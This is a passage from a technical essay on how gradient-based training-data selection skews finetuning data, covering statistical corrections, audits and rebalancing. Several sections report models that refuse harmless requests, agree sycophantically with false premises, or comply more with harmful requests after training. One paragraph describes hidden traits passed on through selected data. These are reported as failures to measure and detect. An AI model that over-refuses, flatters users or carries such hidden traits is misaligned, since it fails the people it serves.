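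Zadrozny demonstrated this with charity donation records in which the average donation was 15.62. When donors with higher incomes had a 90% chance of selection and the rest had a 30% chance, the average in the selected data was consistently too high. Weighting the lower-income donors three times as heavily as the others brought the average back to 15.62, with slightly more variation between samples.

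Selection can even depend on the residual, as long as it is random and the probabilities are known. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) favors examples whose labels have low probability under a preliminary model, then applies a simple correction. If logistic regression is the right model and the preliminary estimates are good, the corrected estimates have only twice the variance of estimates from the full dataset, even if the full dataset is much larger than the selected sample.

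Top-k selection has no such randomness. It selects every candidate above the cutoff with probability 1 and every candidate below it with probability 0. Inverse-probability weighting requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of example has some chance of selection. Under top-k, the selected examples all get a weight of 1, so weighting changes nothing, and the rejected ones would need a weight of 1/0, which is undefined.

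Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) calculated in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that when a selection rule never chooses some examples, the weighted estimate of the average loss is too low by the total loss on those examples divided by the size of the pool. Suppose 40% of a pool consists of conflicting examples with an average loss of 2, and the rest have an average loss of 0.05. The true average is 0.83, but if the selector never chooses a conflicting example, the estimate is 0.03.

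Their solution is to add randomness. A selector can sample examples with probabilities based on their scores, or it can usually take the highest-scoring examples but sometimes choose at random. Suppose a developer with 200,000 candidates and a budget of 10,000 keeps the 9,000 with the highest scores and draws another 1,000 at random from the remaining 191,000. Each random example represents 191 candidates, so it gets a weight of 191. Overlap holds, but the random examples carry almost all the weight. By a standard measure, the 10,000 weighted examples are about as informative about the pool as 1,100 chosen at random.

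A developer who knows the selection rule may be able to correct for it without overlap if they also know the distribution of the errors. In the normal example, a developer who kept the top 5% could subtract 2.06 from the estimate. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020) gives an efficient way to recover a linear relationship from data that leaves out a known range of outcomes. Doing so is harder when the range is unknown, and the method in *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024) assumes normally distributed inputs. No comparable formula describes how the responses to a request vary, so a developer can't calculate what the missing refusals would have been.

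### The developer wants a different model

Economists correct for selection to recover the relationship in the whole population, whereas a developer selects data because a model trained on the whole pool would be worse. Weighting the selected examples to match the pool would undo the selection, and a random sample would have given the same result with less computation.

The formulas are still useful if the economist's population is replaced with the examples that occur in deployment. Each kind of example would then be weighted by its share in deployment divided by its share of the selected data. If long refusals with reasons make up 30% of good refusals in deployment and 3% of the selected ones, each would get a weight of 10. If the selector has kept none, no weight will help. The developer therefore needs overlap only for the kinds of example that matter in deployment, not for the entire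 pool. But the deployment shares are unknown, and Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting selection bias can be ineffective or even harmful when training deep neural networks.

The unobserved selection happens earlier, when someone writes the target set. The person who wrote twenty apologetic refusals in an afternoon chose which dangers to cover and how to respond to them, and left no record of the refusals that didn't come to mind. Nobody can recover this choice from the selector's code, which starts from the finished target set. This earlier selection is closer to Heckman's problem, since the writer's unrecorded habits may affect both which examples exist and what they contain. It is also easier to fix than in economics. An economist can't make people take jobs to observe their wages, but a developer can ask more people to write refusals and can draw the requests at random from real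 use.

### A variable that affects only selection

Heckman's method works best with an *excluded variable*, also called an instrument for selection, which affects whether an observation enters the data but not its outcome. Suppose a lottery gives some women free childcare. 80% of the winners work, earning $20.80 an hour on average, while 40% of the losers work, earning $22.40. The lottery did not change anyone's wage offer, so the difference in average wages must come from selection.

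A method that Gkatzionis and colleagues review, developed by Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth, makes the calculation simple. It assumes that the gap δ between the average offers of women who work and those who don't is the same for winners and losers. The average wage of working women then exceeds the average offer μ by δ times the share who don't work:

20.80 = μ + 0.2δ and 22.40 = μ + 0.6δ

The solution is δ = 4 and μ = 20, so the average offer is $20, which is lower than either observed average. In simulations by Gkatzionis and colleagues, both this method and Heckman's could reduce selection bias, but the estimates were sometimes very imprecise.

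Without an excluded variable, Heckman's method relies on the curvature of the inverse Mills ratio, which is slight. As the selection index wγ rises from −3 to −2 to −1, the ratio falls from 3.28 to 2.37 to 1.53, which is almost a straight line. If the same features determine both wages and selection, the regression can hardly separate the ratio's effect from theirs. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) cites a simulation in which ordinary regression on the biased data beat Heckman-type methods that lacked a valid excluded variable. The problem would be worse at small budgets, because the ratio is closest to a straight line where selection is rare.

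In data selection, the random seed, which determines a program's random choices, might serve as a variable that affects selection without otherwise affecting the outcome. In LESS, one seed determines the warm-up sample and another could determine the random projection. Either can change which examples are selected, but neither changes what a good response to a request would be. Gkatzionis and colleagues note that only the first condition, that the variable affects selection, is testable in general. A developer could test it here by running the selector with several seeds and counting how often its choices change. The second condition, that the variable does not otherwise affect the outcome, is plausible by design as long as the final training run uses a separate seed. No published study appears to have used a seed this way.

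The seed would probably be a weak instrument. With 8,192 numbers per gradient, the random projection adds an error of about 0.011 to the cosine between two nearly perpendicular gradients. That can reorder candidates close to the cutoff, but it is small compared with the gap of about 0.09 between the average similarities of lists and random examples in He and colleagues' Alpaca data. A shorter projection would add randomness but make the scores less accurate. The warm-up seed may have a larger effect, but a long refusal that ranks far below the cutoff would still be rejected every time. The seed also can't correct for choices made in writing the target set, because those were made before the program ran.

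Gkatzionis and colleagues' examples from surveys include the interviewer's characteristics and how the survey contacted people. For the target set, the equivalent might be the person who wrote each refusal. But writers differ in how they refuse as well as in which requests they think of, so the writer's identity would probably fail the second condition. Assigning requests to writers at random would be safer.

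### Heckman-type methods in machine learning

*Domain Generalization via Heckman-Type Selection Models* (Kahng et al., 2023) extends Heckman's idea to *domain generalization*, which means training a model on data from several sources, or domains, so that it works on sources it has never seen. The paper treats each domain as a non-random sample from the same population, with selection probabilities that depend on both the features and the outcome. Its method learns the probability that an example belongs to each domain and how domain membership relates to the outcome. It then tries to minimize the expected loss over the whole population rather than over the training domains.

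Kahng and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this gives a lower expected loss than ordinary training. They developed versions for numerical and categorical outcomes and tested them in simulations and on benchmark datasets. However, *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* (2025) collects findings that well-tuned ordinary training matches or beats specialized methods in this field.

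To apply the method to a target set, a developer could treat each writer as a domain. If several people wrote refusals, the model might separate what their examples have in common from each writer's habits. It could not do this with twenty refusals by the same person, because they would form only one domain. The method also predicts numbers or categories, while a refusal is a sequence of tokens.

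Finding an excluded variable is difficult, so Mai and Wu let a program choose which features to leave out of the outcome equation. The program searches for choices that predict the observed outcomes well and keep the correlation between the errors within a range the user considers plausible. They report that it predicts better than other regression methods on real datasets. But a good fit to the selected data can't prove that a feature has no effect on the outcome.

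*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) combines Heckman's model with neural networks. Its simulation used 2,000 training points, and the noise in the outcome had a standard deviation of 0.5. Some inputs were much less likely to be selected than others, and selection also depended on a hidden factor that had a correlation of 0.9 with this noise. For inputs that selection had made rare, the table shows how often the true outcome fell inside the networks' 90% prediction intervals when an excluded variable was available.

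| Method | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Bias in the average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Exact inverse-probability weights | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman's two steps | 88.9% | 0.002 |

Weighting made the predictions worse, even though the weights used the true selection probabilities given the observed variables. The weights gave the most influence to the few examples selected despite a low probability of selection, which had the most unusual errors. Weighting can correct the mix of inputs, but it can't correct outcomes that are unrepresentative for a given input.

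Without an excluded variable, the intervals from Heckman's two-step method covered only 40.3% of outcomes, and its bias was 0.778. Fitting both equations at once raised coverage to 84.7%, but mainly because the intervals were very wide. The bias was still 0.582, and the estimated correlation of the errors was 0.14 instead of 0.9. The simulation also favored Heckman's method, because it drew the errors from the normal distribution that the method assumes. Howe then used real data on house prices and wine quality, imposing the selection artificially and supplying an excluded variable. On these data, the two-step correction still gave the best-calibrated intervals for the under-sampled inputs.

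Howe then applied the classic model to published benchmark results, which are also a selected sample because researchers choose which scores to report. No excluded variable was available. In 8 of 13 cases, the estimated correlation went to exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it.

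## How can a skewed selection be detected?

A developer can look for skew in the selected data, in how the ranking changes with a different target set, and in the behavior of trained models. Checking the data requires only a program that labels features. Re-ranking the pool takes little compute once its gradients are stored, but behavioral checks may require training several extra models.

### Counting features

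Descriptions of what LESS selects long omitted how common the same features were in the pool. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured this for answer format in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They labelled the format of every example in Xia and colleagues' released selections and estimated each format's share of the pool from a sample. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

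| Target benchmark | Format of its answers | Share of pool | Enrichment ratio | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 | about 3% |
| BBH | Written-out reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 | about 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 | about 48% |

Each selection over-represented the format of its own target, although the pool contained no data from the three benchmarks. This is direct evidence that a real gradient selector enriched its selections for format, but it does not show that the enrichment did harm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in a matching format often improves benchmark scores.

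The feature with the largest ratio is not always the one whose share of the data changed most. For MMLU, a format with a ratio of 3.7 grew from 0.9% of the pool to about 3% of the selection. Long answers had a ratio of 0.2 and fell from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection.

Ratios are especially misleading for features that are already common. In the earlier two-feature calculation, agreeing examples rose from 60% to 99%, a ratio of only 1.65, while conflicting examples fell from 40% to 1%, a ratio of about 0.03. An audit should report the second ratio and the number of conflicting examples, because a selection of 10,000 would contain only about 100 examples that could teach the model to tell the features apart.

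Labelling errors can hide such a loss. Suppose a labelling program misses 10% of conflicting examples and wrongly marks 5% of the others as conflicting. A pool with 40% conflicting examples would appear to have 39%, and a selection with 1.2% would appear to have 6%. The ratio would then look like 0.15 instead of 0.03. Zeng and colleagues correct for this with error rates measured on examples that people have labelled:

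true share = (observed share − f) / (1 − f − m)

where f is the rate of false positives and m the rate of misses. Here, (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives back the true 1.2%.

### Comparing lengths and other quantities

For features that vary by degree, such as length, a developer can use the *standardized difference*, which is the average in the selected set minus the average in the pool, divided by the standard deviation in the pool. If the pool's refusals average 120 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, and the selected refusals average 64, the standardized difference is −0.7. A trivial difference can be statistically significant just because the dataset is large, but its standardized difference will still be small.

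Selected refusals should be compared with the refusals in the pool, not with the pool as a whole. If refusals are shorter than other responses, a selector that correctly keeps more of them will lower the average response length of the dataset, even if it doesn't favor short refusals over long ones. Enrichment ratios should also be calculated within refusals for the same reason.

A standardized difference can also be zero when the selection differs greatly from the pool. If the pool's refusals are spread evenly from 20 to 220 tokens, a selection made up entirely of 120-token refusals has the same average length. Comparing the share of refusals in each length range would reveal the difference.

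### Predicting selection from form alone

Counting features one at a time can miss changes in how they combine, as the earlier collider example showed. Suppose a pool has 100 refusals of each of four kinds: short or long, with or without an apology. A selector keeps only the short refusals with apologies and the long ones without. Half the selected refusals are short and half include an apology, just as in the pool, so both enrichment ratios are 1 even though the selection has no long refusals with apologies and no short ones without.

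A developer can detect this by training a small classifier to predict which refusals the selector kept, using only length, layout and opening words. An AUC well above 0.5 on held-out refusals would mean that these features help predict selection. The classifier must be able to represent combinations of features. In this example, a decision tree would reach an AUC of 1, while a linear classifier that treats length and apology separately would stay at 0.5.

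The predicted probabilities can also be used to find kinds of refusal that lack overlap, since their probabilities are near zero. The developer can then read some examples to decide whether these refusals matter in deployment.

The AUC can be high even if the selector didn't respond to form. If refusals about weapons tend to be short, a selector that selects them for their subject will also select short refusals. A low AUC doesn't rule out skew in features that the developer left out of the classifier.

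### Rewriting the target set

A more direct test is to change the style of the target set but not its meaning, then rank the pool again. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026, *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*) wrote five versions of the target sets for five benchmarks. For example, they replaced "Solve the following math problem" with "Work through the problem and give the answer" for school mathematics.

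They then selected the top 5% of the pool with each version and measured the overlap between every pair of selections. Their measure, the *Jaccard similarity*, is the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in at least one. The table gives the averages for LESS.

| Target benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 41.4% | 62.8% |
| MMLU | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| BBH | 68.9% | 48.6% |
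| GSM8K | 46.1% | 13.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a passage) | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| Average | 48.2% | 40.0% |

A Jaccard similarity of 48% means that two selections of equal size have about 65% of their examples in common. A similarity of 13% means they share about 23%. Two random selections, each containing 5% of the data, would share about 5% of their examples, for a similarity of about 2.6%. The rankings are far from random, but small changes in wording can replace a third or more of the selection.

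Some of this turnover may not be due to style. One version of the BBH target set replaced the instructions for each task with "Answer the question below", which removes some content. Low overlap may also be harmless if many candidates are about equally useful. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 scored 74.5% whether trained on LESS's selection or a random one. A developer should therefore compare the features of the two selections as well as their overlap.

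For the twenty apologetic refusals, the test would keep the requests and rewrite the responses as longer refusals with reasons. If the rewritten examples then dropped from the top of the ranking, the original style must have put them there. Gu and colleagues changed only the wording around the answers. Rewriting the responses could have a larger effect, because the loss is computed only on response tokens.

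The test takes little compute because the candidates' gradients don't change. In the same study, computing them took 70 of the 74 GPU-hours that LESS needed, while comparing them with a target set took less than a minute. Gu and colleagues also used the rewritten versions to find the model layer whose gradients were strong but changed little with wording. A selector that combined this layer's gradients with a measure of text similarity raised the average overlap to 58% for Llama 2 and 49% for Qwen3. Its selections were steadier than those of LESS but still changed a good deal with wording.

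### A placebo target set

A developer can check for skew with a placebo target set, which has the style of the real one without the behavior. For the apologetic refusals, it could hold twenty short apologies for late parcels, each followed by help. The developer ranks the pool once with each target set and compares the top 5% of each ranking. If the rankings were unrelated, about 5% of the examples in one selection would also be in the other. If half the examples overlapped, style alone would be enough to get many candidates selected.

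Kim and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on gradients. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, which they grouped into true-or-false judgments, four-option multiple choice, and JSON answers. This gave them datasets with the same questions in different formats, and others with different questions in the same format.

Individual gradients are noisy, so the researchers corrected the average cosine between two datasets for the variation within each. If examples have an average cosine of 0.1 with others in their own dataset and 0.04 with those in the other dataset, the corrected value is 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4.

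The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between datasets that shared only a type of format and about zero between datasets that shared only their questions. This pattern appeared in eight models from four families, and at training stages from early pretraining onward.

This separates form from reasoning, which the three published comparisons from LESS could not do, and it suggests that form matters more. The result may be less extreme for refusals, because a one-letter answer is almost all format, while a refusal with reasons has many tokens whose content depends on the request. Kim and colleagues also compared whole datasets without using them to select training data.

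A placebo can fail if it contains part of the real behavior. "Sorry, I have no live weather data" is a poor placebo because it declines a request, so some of its similarity to a refusal of a harmful request may come from declining. An apology followed by help avoids this problem.

### Training on either side of the cutoff

Economists often compare people just above and just below a threshold, such as the pass mark for a scholarship, because the two groups should be alike in most other ways. A developer who keeps the top 5% of a pool could similarly train one model on the examples ranked between 4% and 5% and another on those between 5% and 6%. If the models behave alike, the score makes little difference near the cutoff, and the developer could replace some selected examples with conflicting ones from just below it without losing much.

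The distance-band experiment in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* suggests this may often be the case, because finer differences within its closest band hardly affected test performance.

The test is a poor way to detect the skew itself. In the earlier calculation, with a gap of 1.6 and a pool in which 60% of examples agree, about 98% of examples agree in both bands. The two models would train on almost the same mixture, so they could learn the same shortcut. Only a comparison with a random sample of the same size would expose that shortcut. Each comparison also needs several training runs, because the differences between such similar bands are probably small.

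### Reversing the feature in test requests

Test cases are most informative when the incidental feature points to the wrong response. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, takes examples that contain a suspected cue but not its usual label, and tests whether the classifier predicts that label more often on them than on examples without the cue.

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 200 harmless requests that contain an alarming word (30%) and 20 of 200 that don't (10%). The standard error of the difference is 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But gradient-based selection may not be the cause. If a model trained on a random selection refuses 28% and 10%, nearly all of the gap came from the pool or the original model, and gradient-based selection added about 2 points.

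A cue may also matter only in combination with something else. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compared an OLMo 2 model before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected responses. On 120 harmful requests with instructions about how to write or format the answer, such as a word limit, the model gave harmful responses much more often after the training. Without those instructions, it refused both before and after, so testing only plain requests would not have revealed the change.

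Xiao and colleagues found that finetuning on one style weakened refusals of requests in that style. They tested each model on harmful requests written in six styles. The results were similar whether the phrase that set the style came at the beginning or the end of the request. A developer who tested only one style could miss the problem or overestimate how widely it applied.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used reversed cues to test Tulu 3, a model trained on the public dataset of the same name. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 training examples correct a false premise, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also learned to reject true premises phrased the same way, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining with fewer of these examples reduced the error, which confirms that they contributed to it. They make up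 less than 0.03% of the data, so most audits would not have counted them.

In another test, Murray and colleagues laid out 1,500 logic questions like Tulu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. The model's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, which was not trained on Tulu 3's data, showed hardly any change in its results, so the new layout had not simply made the questions harder.

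None of the shortcuts in these studies came from gradient selection. The studies show that training data can produce shortcuts without it, and they demonstrate how to test for them.

### An audit that links data to behavior

Zeng and colleagues counted features in selected data and measured how models finetuned on it behaved. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on selections from a pool of about 300,000 examples, with three random seeds for each selector. The loss selector chose examples that the model predicted poorly, the quality selector chose highly rated ones, and the diversity selector spread its choices across topics. They also introduced Alignment-Aware Selection (AAS), which starts from another selector's scores but is designed to match the pool's mix of styles and behaviors.

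The table shows the results when each selector kept 10% of the pool's tokens. Sycophancy errors are cases where the model agreed with a false premise or a leading opinion.

| Selector | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Tokens per answer | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7% |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5% |
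| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8% |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4% |
| AAS | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 25.2% |

Selecting data by loss and selecting it by quality produced models that differed by only 0.8 points in task score but by 8.2 points in how often they refused harmful requests. A developer who looked only at task scores would have had little reason to prefer either method.

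The enrichment ratios explain some of the changes in behavior.

| Feature of the selected data | Loss | Quality | Diversity | AAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Refusal phrases | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Hedging | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Agreement with the user's premise | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

Models trained on selections that favored long answers gave longer answers, and those trained on selections that favored agreement were more sycophantic. Refusals did not follow this pattern. The loss selector over-sampled refusal phrases by 25%, yet the model trained on its selection refused *fewer* harmful requests and more harmless ones than the random baseline did. Counting refusals in the selected data is evidently not enough to predict when a model will refuse. Zeng and colleagues also report the ratios without the pool shares, so readers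 cannot tell how many examples of each kind remained after selection.

The *drift score* combines eight measures of behavior into a single distance from the model trained on random data. The table shows how the score changed with the budget.

| Selector | Keep 1% | Keep 5% | Keep 10% | Keep 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Quality | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Diversity | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
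| AAS | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The selectors ranked in the same order at every budget. Quality selection's advantage over random selection in task score shrank along with the drift, from 4.6 points at the 1% budget to 2.1 points at 25%.

AAS reduces drift by subtracting a penalty from the total score of the selected examples. The penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the average features of the selection and those of the pool. The program adds one example at a time, so once long answers are over-represented, it is less likely to add more. At the 10% budget, AAS cut the quality selector's drift from 0.36 to 0.13 and lowered the task score by only 0.2 points. Balancing topics alone reduced drift to 0.29, balancing style to 0.21 and balancing refusals to 0.18.

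Some of this success follows from the definitions, because the drift score measures distance from a model trained on a random sample of the pool, and AAS makes the selection resemble the pool. If the pool contains too few reasoned refusals, AAS will preserve the shortage. A developer could replace the pool's averages in the penalty with estimates for deployment.

The drift score is also hard to interpret. It divides the change in each behavior by that behavior's standard deviation across seeds under random selection, then combines the results as a distance. Quality selection raised refusals of harmless requests by 4.8 points, so for its total drift to be 0.36, the standard deviation of that measure would have to be at least 4.8 / 0.36, or about 13 points, although the average was only 9.6%. The differences in the first table would mean little with that much noise, but if the noise was smaller,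 the drift scores should have been much larger. Weights well below 1 could explain the discrepancy, but the standard version of the formula sets every weight to 1.

The published seed variation, 0.3 to 0.5 points, covers only the task score, so it doesn't show how much other behaviors vary between seeds. The significance test doesn't help much either. It resamples the three seeds and counts a behavior as changed if the 95% interval excludes zero. With three seeds, that happens whenever all three differences have the same sign, which would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

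The raw measurements are therefore more useful than the drift scores, but they need replication because Zeng and colleagues tested only one model. They did not test a gradient-alignment selector, so their study shows what an audit of one could measure but does not predict the results.

### How strong would an unlabelled feature have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong an unlabelled feature would have to be to overturn a conclusion about what the selector responds to. For example, a developer might conclude that the selector responds to the core feature because refusals of harmful requests score higher than other responses of the same length and layout. The higher scores might instead be due to an unlabelled feature, such as a formal tone.

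One approach, associated with the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, starts with pairs of units that are alike in every recorded feature. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes the approach's central parameter, Γ, as a limit on how far the odds of treatment may differ between the two units in a pair. Here the treatment is refusing because of harm, and the outcome is the selector's score.

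Suppose the developer has 100 pairs, each with one harm-based refusal and one other response, and the refusal scores higher in 70. If tone and other hidden features have no connection with refusing, Γ is 1 and the refusal would score higher in about 50 pairs by chance. If Γ is 1.5, hidden features could raise the refusal's chance of scoring higher to 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%, and 70 out of 100 would still be unusual. If Γ is 2, that chance could be 67%, and 70 would not be unusual. The conclusion therefore holds unless a hidden feature could nearly double the odds of the refusal scoring higher.

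Economists more often compare hidden features with recorded ones. They commonly add control variables to a regression and tend to trust the estimate of interest if it barely changes. Oster (2019) showed in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* that they must also consider how much the controls raise R², the share of variation in the outcome that the regression explains. Controls that explain almost nothing would leave the estimate unchanged even if important variables were missing.

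Oster's δ is the strength of selection on hidden features, relative to selection on recorded ones, that would reduce the estimate to zero. A simplified version of the formula is

δ ≈ b₁(R₁ − R₀) / [(b₀ − b₁)(R_max − R₁)]

where b₀ and R₀ are the estimate and R² before adding the controls, b₁ and R₁ are the values afterward, and R_max is the R² that a regression with every relevant feature would reach. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, controls for visibility raised R² from 0.025 to 0.130. Hidden selection would have had to be about six times as strong as selection on those controls to eliminate one of the main associations.

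*Synthesizing the Counterfactual* (2026), a study of palliative care and depression among spouses, reports a δ above 10 and calls the result very robust. But R² was 0.45 both before and after the controls were added. Because the controls barely changed R², the large δ is weak evidence that the result is robust.

The usual way of setting R_max doesn't suit data selection. The palliative care study follows the convention of 1.3 times R₁, which makes sense if much of the outcome is unpredictable. But a selector calculates its score from the text of an example, so a complete list of text features would explain all of the variation, and R_max should be 1. Suppose controlling for length and layout reduces the gap in scores between harm-based refusals and other responses from 0.10 to 0.08 and raises R² from 0.10 to 0.30. Then δ is about 8.9 under the usual convention and about 1.1 if R_max is 1.

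It is also hard to argue that recorded features are a good guide to hidden ones. Economists try to record the variables they think matter most, such as education in a study of wages, whereas an auditor of training data often records length and lists because a program can count them easily. Oster (2013), an earlier version of the paper, used randomized studies in economics to suggest suitable limits, but there is no comparable evidence for features of text.

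Some economists also criticize the method. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that there are many ways to define the relative importance of hidden variables, and that researchers cannot tell from data alone which is right. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) shows that the corrected estimate can jump from one side of zero to the other as the assumed strength of hidden selection increases. Hidden features weaker than δ might therefore reverse the estimate's sign.

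Γ has a further limitation if the treatment is selection itself. Top-k selection is deterministic, so when two candidates with the same labelled features fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, no finite limit can describe the difference in their odds of selection.

### Searching for features nobody labelled

A developer can reread the training data and label more features, but it is hard to know which ones to look for. Murray and colleagues automated part of this search with a program called SURF. It combines descriptions of requests, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and has a language model write requests that fit them. Another model scores the tested model's responses for a given kind of failure, such as an unwarranted refusal. SURF then concentrates on the descriptions that led to the worst responses.

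SURF searched for requests that models refuse without good reason. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, all 75 requests it returned led to an unwarranted refusal. Because SURF looks for failures, this result does not estimate how often they happen in ordinary use. Rewording the requests usually reduced the failure rate only slightly, so most failures did not depend on exact wording.

A companion program, TURF, traces a failure back to the training data. It finds the 1,000 training responses most similar to the bad response in the relevant respect, then counts the features their requests share. When Tulu 3 wrote unrequested code in reply to formal language, 831 of the 1,000 matches were replies to formal, elaborate requests. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, with 85% of those uses in a single set of coding exercises.

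Goodfire searched for failures without specifying one in advance. The researchers represented each test request by how the model's response changed during preference training, and each training pair by the difference between its accepted and rejected responses. When they grouped similar changes, they found a cluster in which the model had begun to comply with harmful requests. They don't claim that this method alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

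Some selection effects may not appear in any feature that a reader could label. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studied a selector that scores pairs of preferred and rejected responses by how much a hidden instruction, such as one to adopt a certain personality, would strengthen a model's preference for the first response. Training on the highest-scoring pairs, without the instruction, increased the trait compared with training on random pairs. The effect also transferred to models other than the one used for scoring. The paper's method, SALVE, recovered prompts that reflected the trait by searching for text, with random pairs as a control. The selector did not use gradients, but the results show that auditors can find every labelled feature balanced and still miss what the selected data will teach a model.

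## Do reweighting and rebalancing repair it?

A developer who finds a skewed selection can change the target set, the score, the selection rule, or the training weights of the selected examples. Corrections at the earlier steps tend to take less work, because reweighting can only adjust examples that the selector has already kept.

### Writing a more varied target set

In the two-feature classifier, agreeing candidates ranked higher only because most target examples agreed. Matched pairs can remove that imbalance for any feature the developer knows about. For each harmful request, the developer writes one refusal with the feature and one without, such as a short apology and an explanation with no apology.

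Balancing several features doesn't require writing every combination. Four versions of each refusal are enough for three features:

| Version | Length | Opening | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Apology | Plain |
| 2 | Short | No apology | List |
| 3 | Long | Apology | List |
| 4 | Long | No apology | Plain |

Each feature appears in half the versions, and knowing one feature doesn't help predict another. This is a fractional factorial design, which can balance up to seven features with eight versions.

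Including equal numbers of examples of each style in the target set doesn't guarantee that the styles have equal influence, because short responses tend to have larger gradients. The developer should therefore normalize each gradient before averaging. Styles are also rarely exact opposites, so a target set balanced between two openings would treat those two alike but could still favor both over a third.

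There is little evidence on how well it works to vary the safe answers in the target set. He et al. compared stock answers with varied ones, but their results were too noisy to show whether variety helped. Kim and Kim found that varied refusals made a model more helpful, but they varied the training data directly and did not use a selector.

### Putting scores on a common scale

A gradient selector can over-sample data for one task simply because that task's target examples produce higher influence scores. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem when LESS was used to choose data for seven benchmarks at once. Each benchmark supplied the same number of target examples, but influence scores were much higher for MMLU than for BBH, so LESS over-sampled data that scored well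 for MMLU. Even on MMLU, Llama 3 8B did no better after training on the 10% of the pool that LESS selected (64.7) than on a random 10% (64.9).

Their method, BIDS, makes two changes. If Aᵢⱼ is the score of candidate i for target example j, BIDS first calculates

normalized Aᵢⱼ = (Aᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of all the candidates' scores for that target example. It then adds one candidate at a time, choosing the one that most exceeds the average of those already selected on any single target example.

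In the earlier example with one short apology and one long refusal as targets, top-k chose two apologies. After normalization, the long refusal's best score is 1.44 and the first apology's is 0.90, so BIDS would choose the long refusal and then the first apology.

The table shows the average score of Llama 3 8B on the seven benchmarks.

| Share of pool kept | Random | LESS | Normalizing only | BIDS |
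|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.3 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 45.6 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 45.7 | 46.1 |

BIDS did better than LESS at every budget, and both of its steps contributed. Its advantage over random selection was small and depended heavily on IFEval, which tests instruction following. At the 15% budget, BIDS scored 22.6 on IFEval against 18.8 for random selection, but random selection averaged slightly higher on the other six tests (50.3 against 50.0).

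Dai and colleagues think target answer length explains part of the imbalance. Among six of the seven benchmarks, those with shorter target answers tended to have higher average scores (a correlation of −0.77), even though LESS uses cosine similarity. Individual benchmarks showed no clear pattern of this kind, so some other difference between the benchmarks may be responsible.

Normalizing can't correct for a feature that all the target examples share. It shifts and rescales all the candidates' scores for a given target example in the same way, so their ranking doesn't change. If all twenty target refusals are short apologies, other short apologies will still rank highest for each of them.

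### Removing a format direction

Another proposal is to remove the part of each gradient that reflects format. A developer could answer the same requests in two formats, average the gradients for each format, and scale the difference between the averages to a length of 1. If f is this direction, each gradient g becomes

g − (g · f) f

In the two-feature classifier, removing the incidental direction would give every candidate the same score, a²/4, so the incidental feature would no longer affect the ranking.

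A language model may not separate the features this cleanly. If the format direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for refusing because of harm, projecting out the format direction also removes 36% of the score that comes from refusing. Kim and colleagues found that datasets with the same format but different questions have similar gradients, which suggests that some format directions are general enough to remove. They did not test whether removing these directions improves selection.

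### Quotas for kinds of safety example

Changing the selection rule can guarantee that some low-ranking examples are selected. Zeng and colleagues' AAS does this by penalizing selections that differ from the pool's mix of features, while a quota directly sets the number of examples of each kind.

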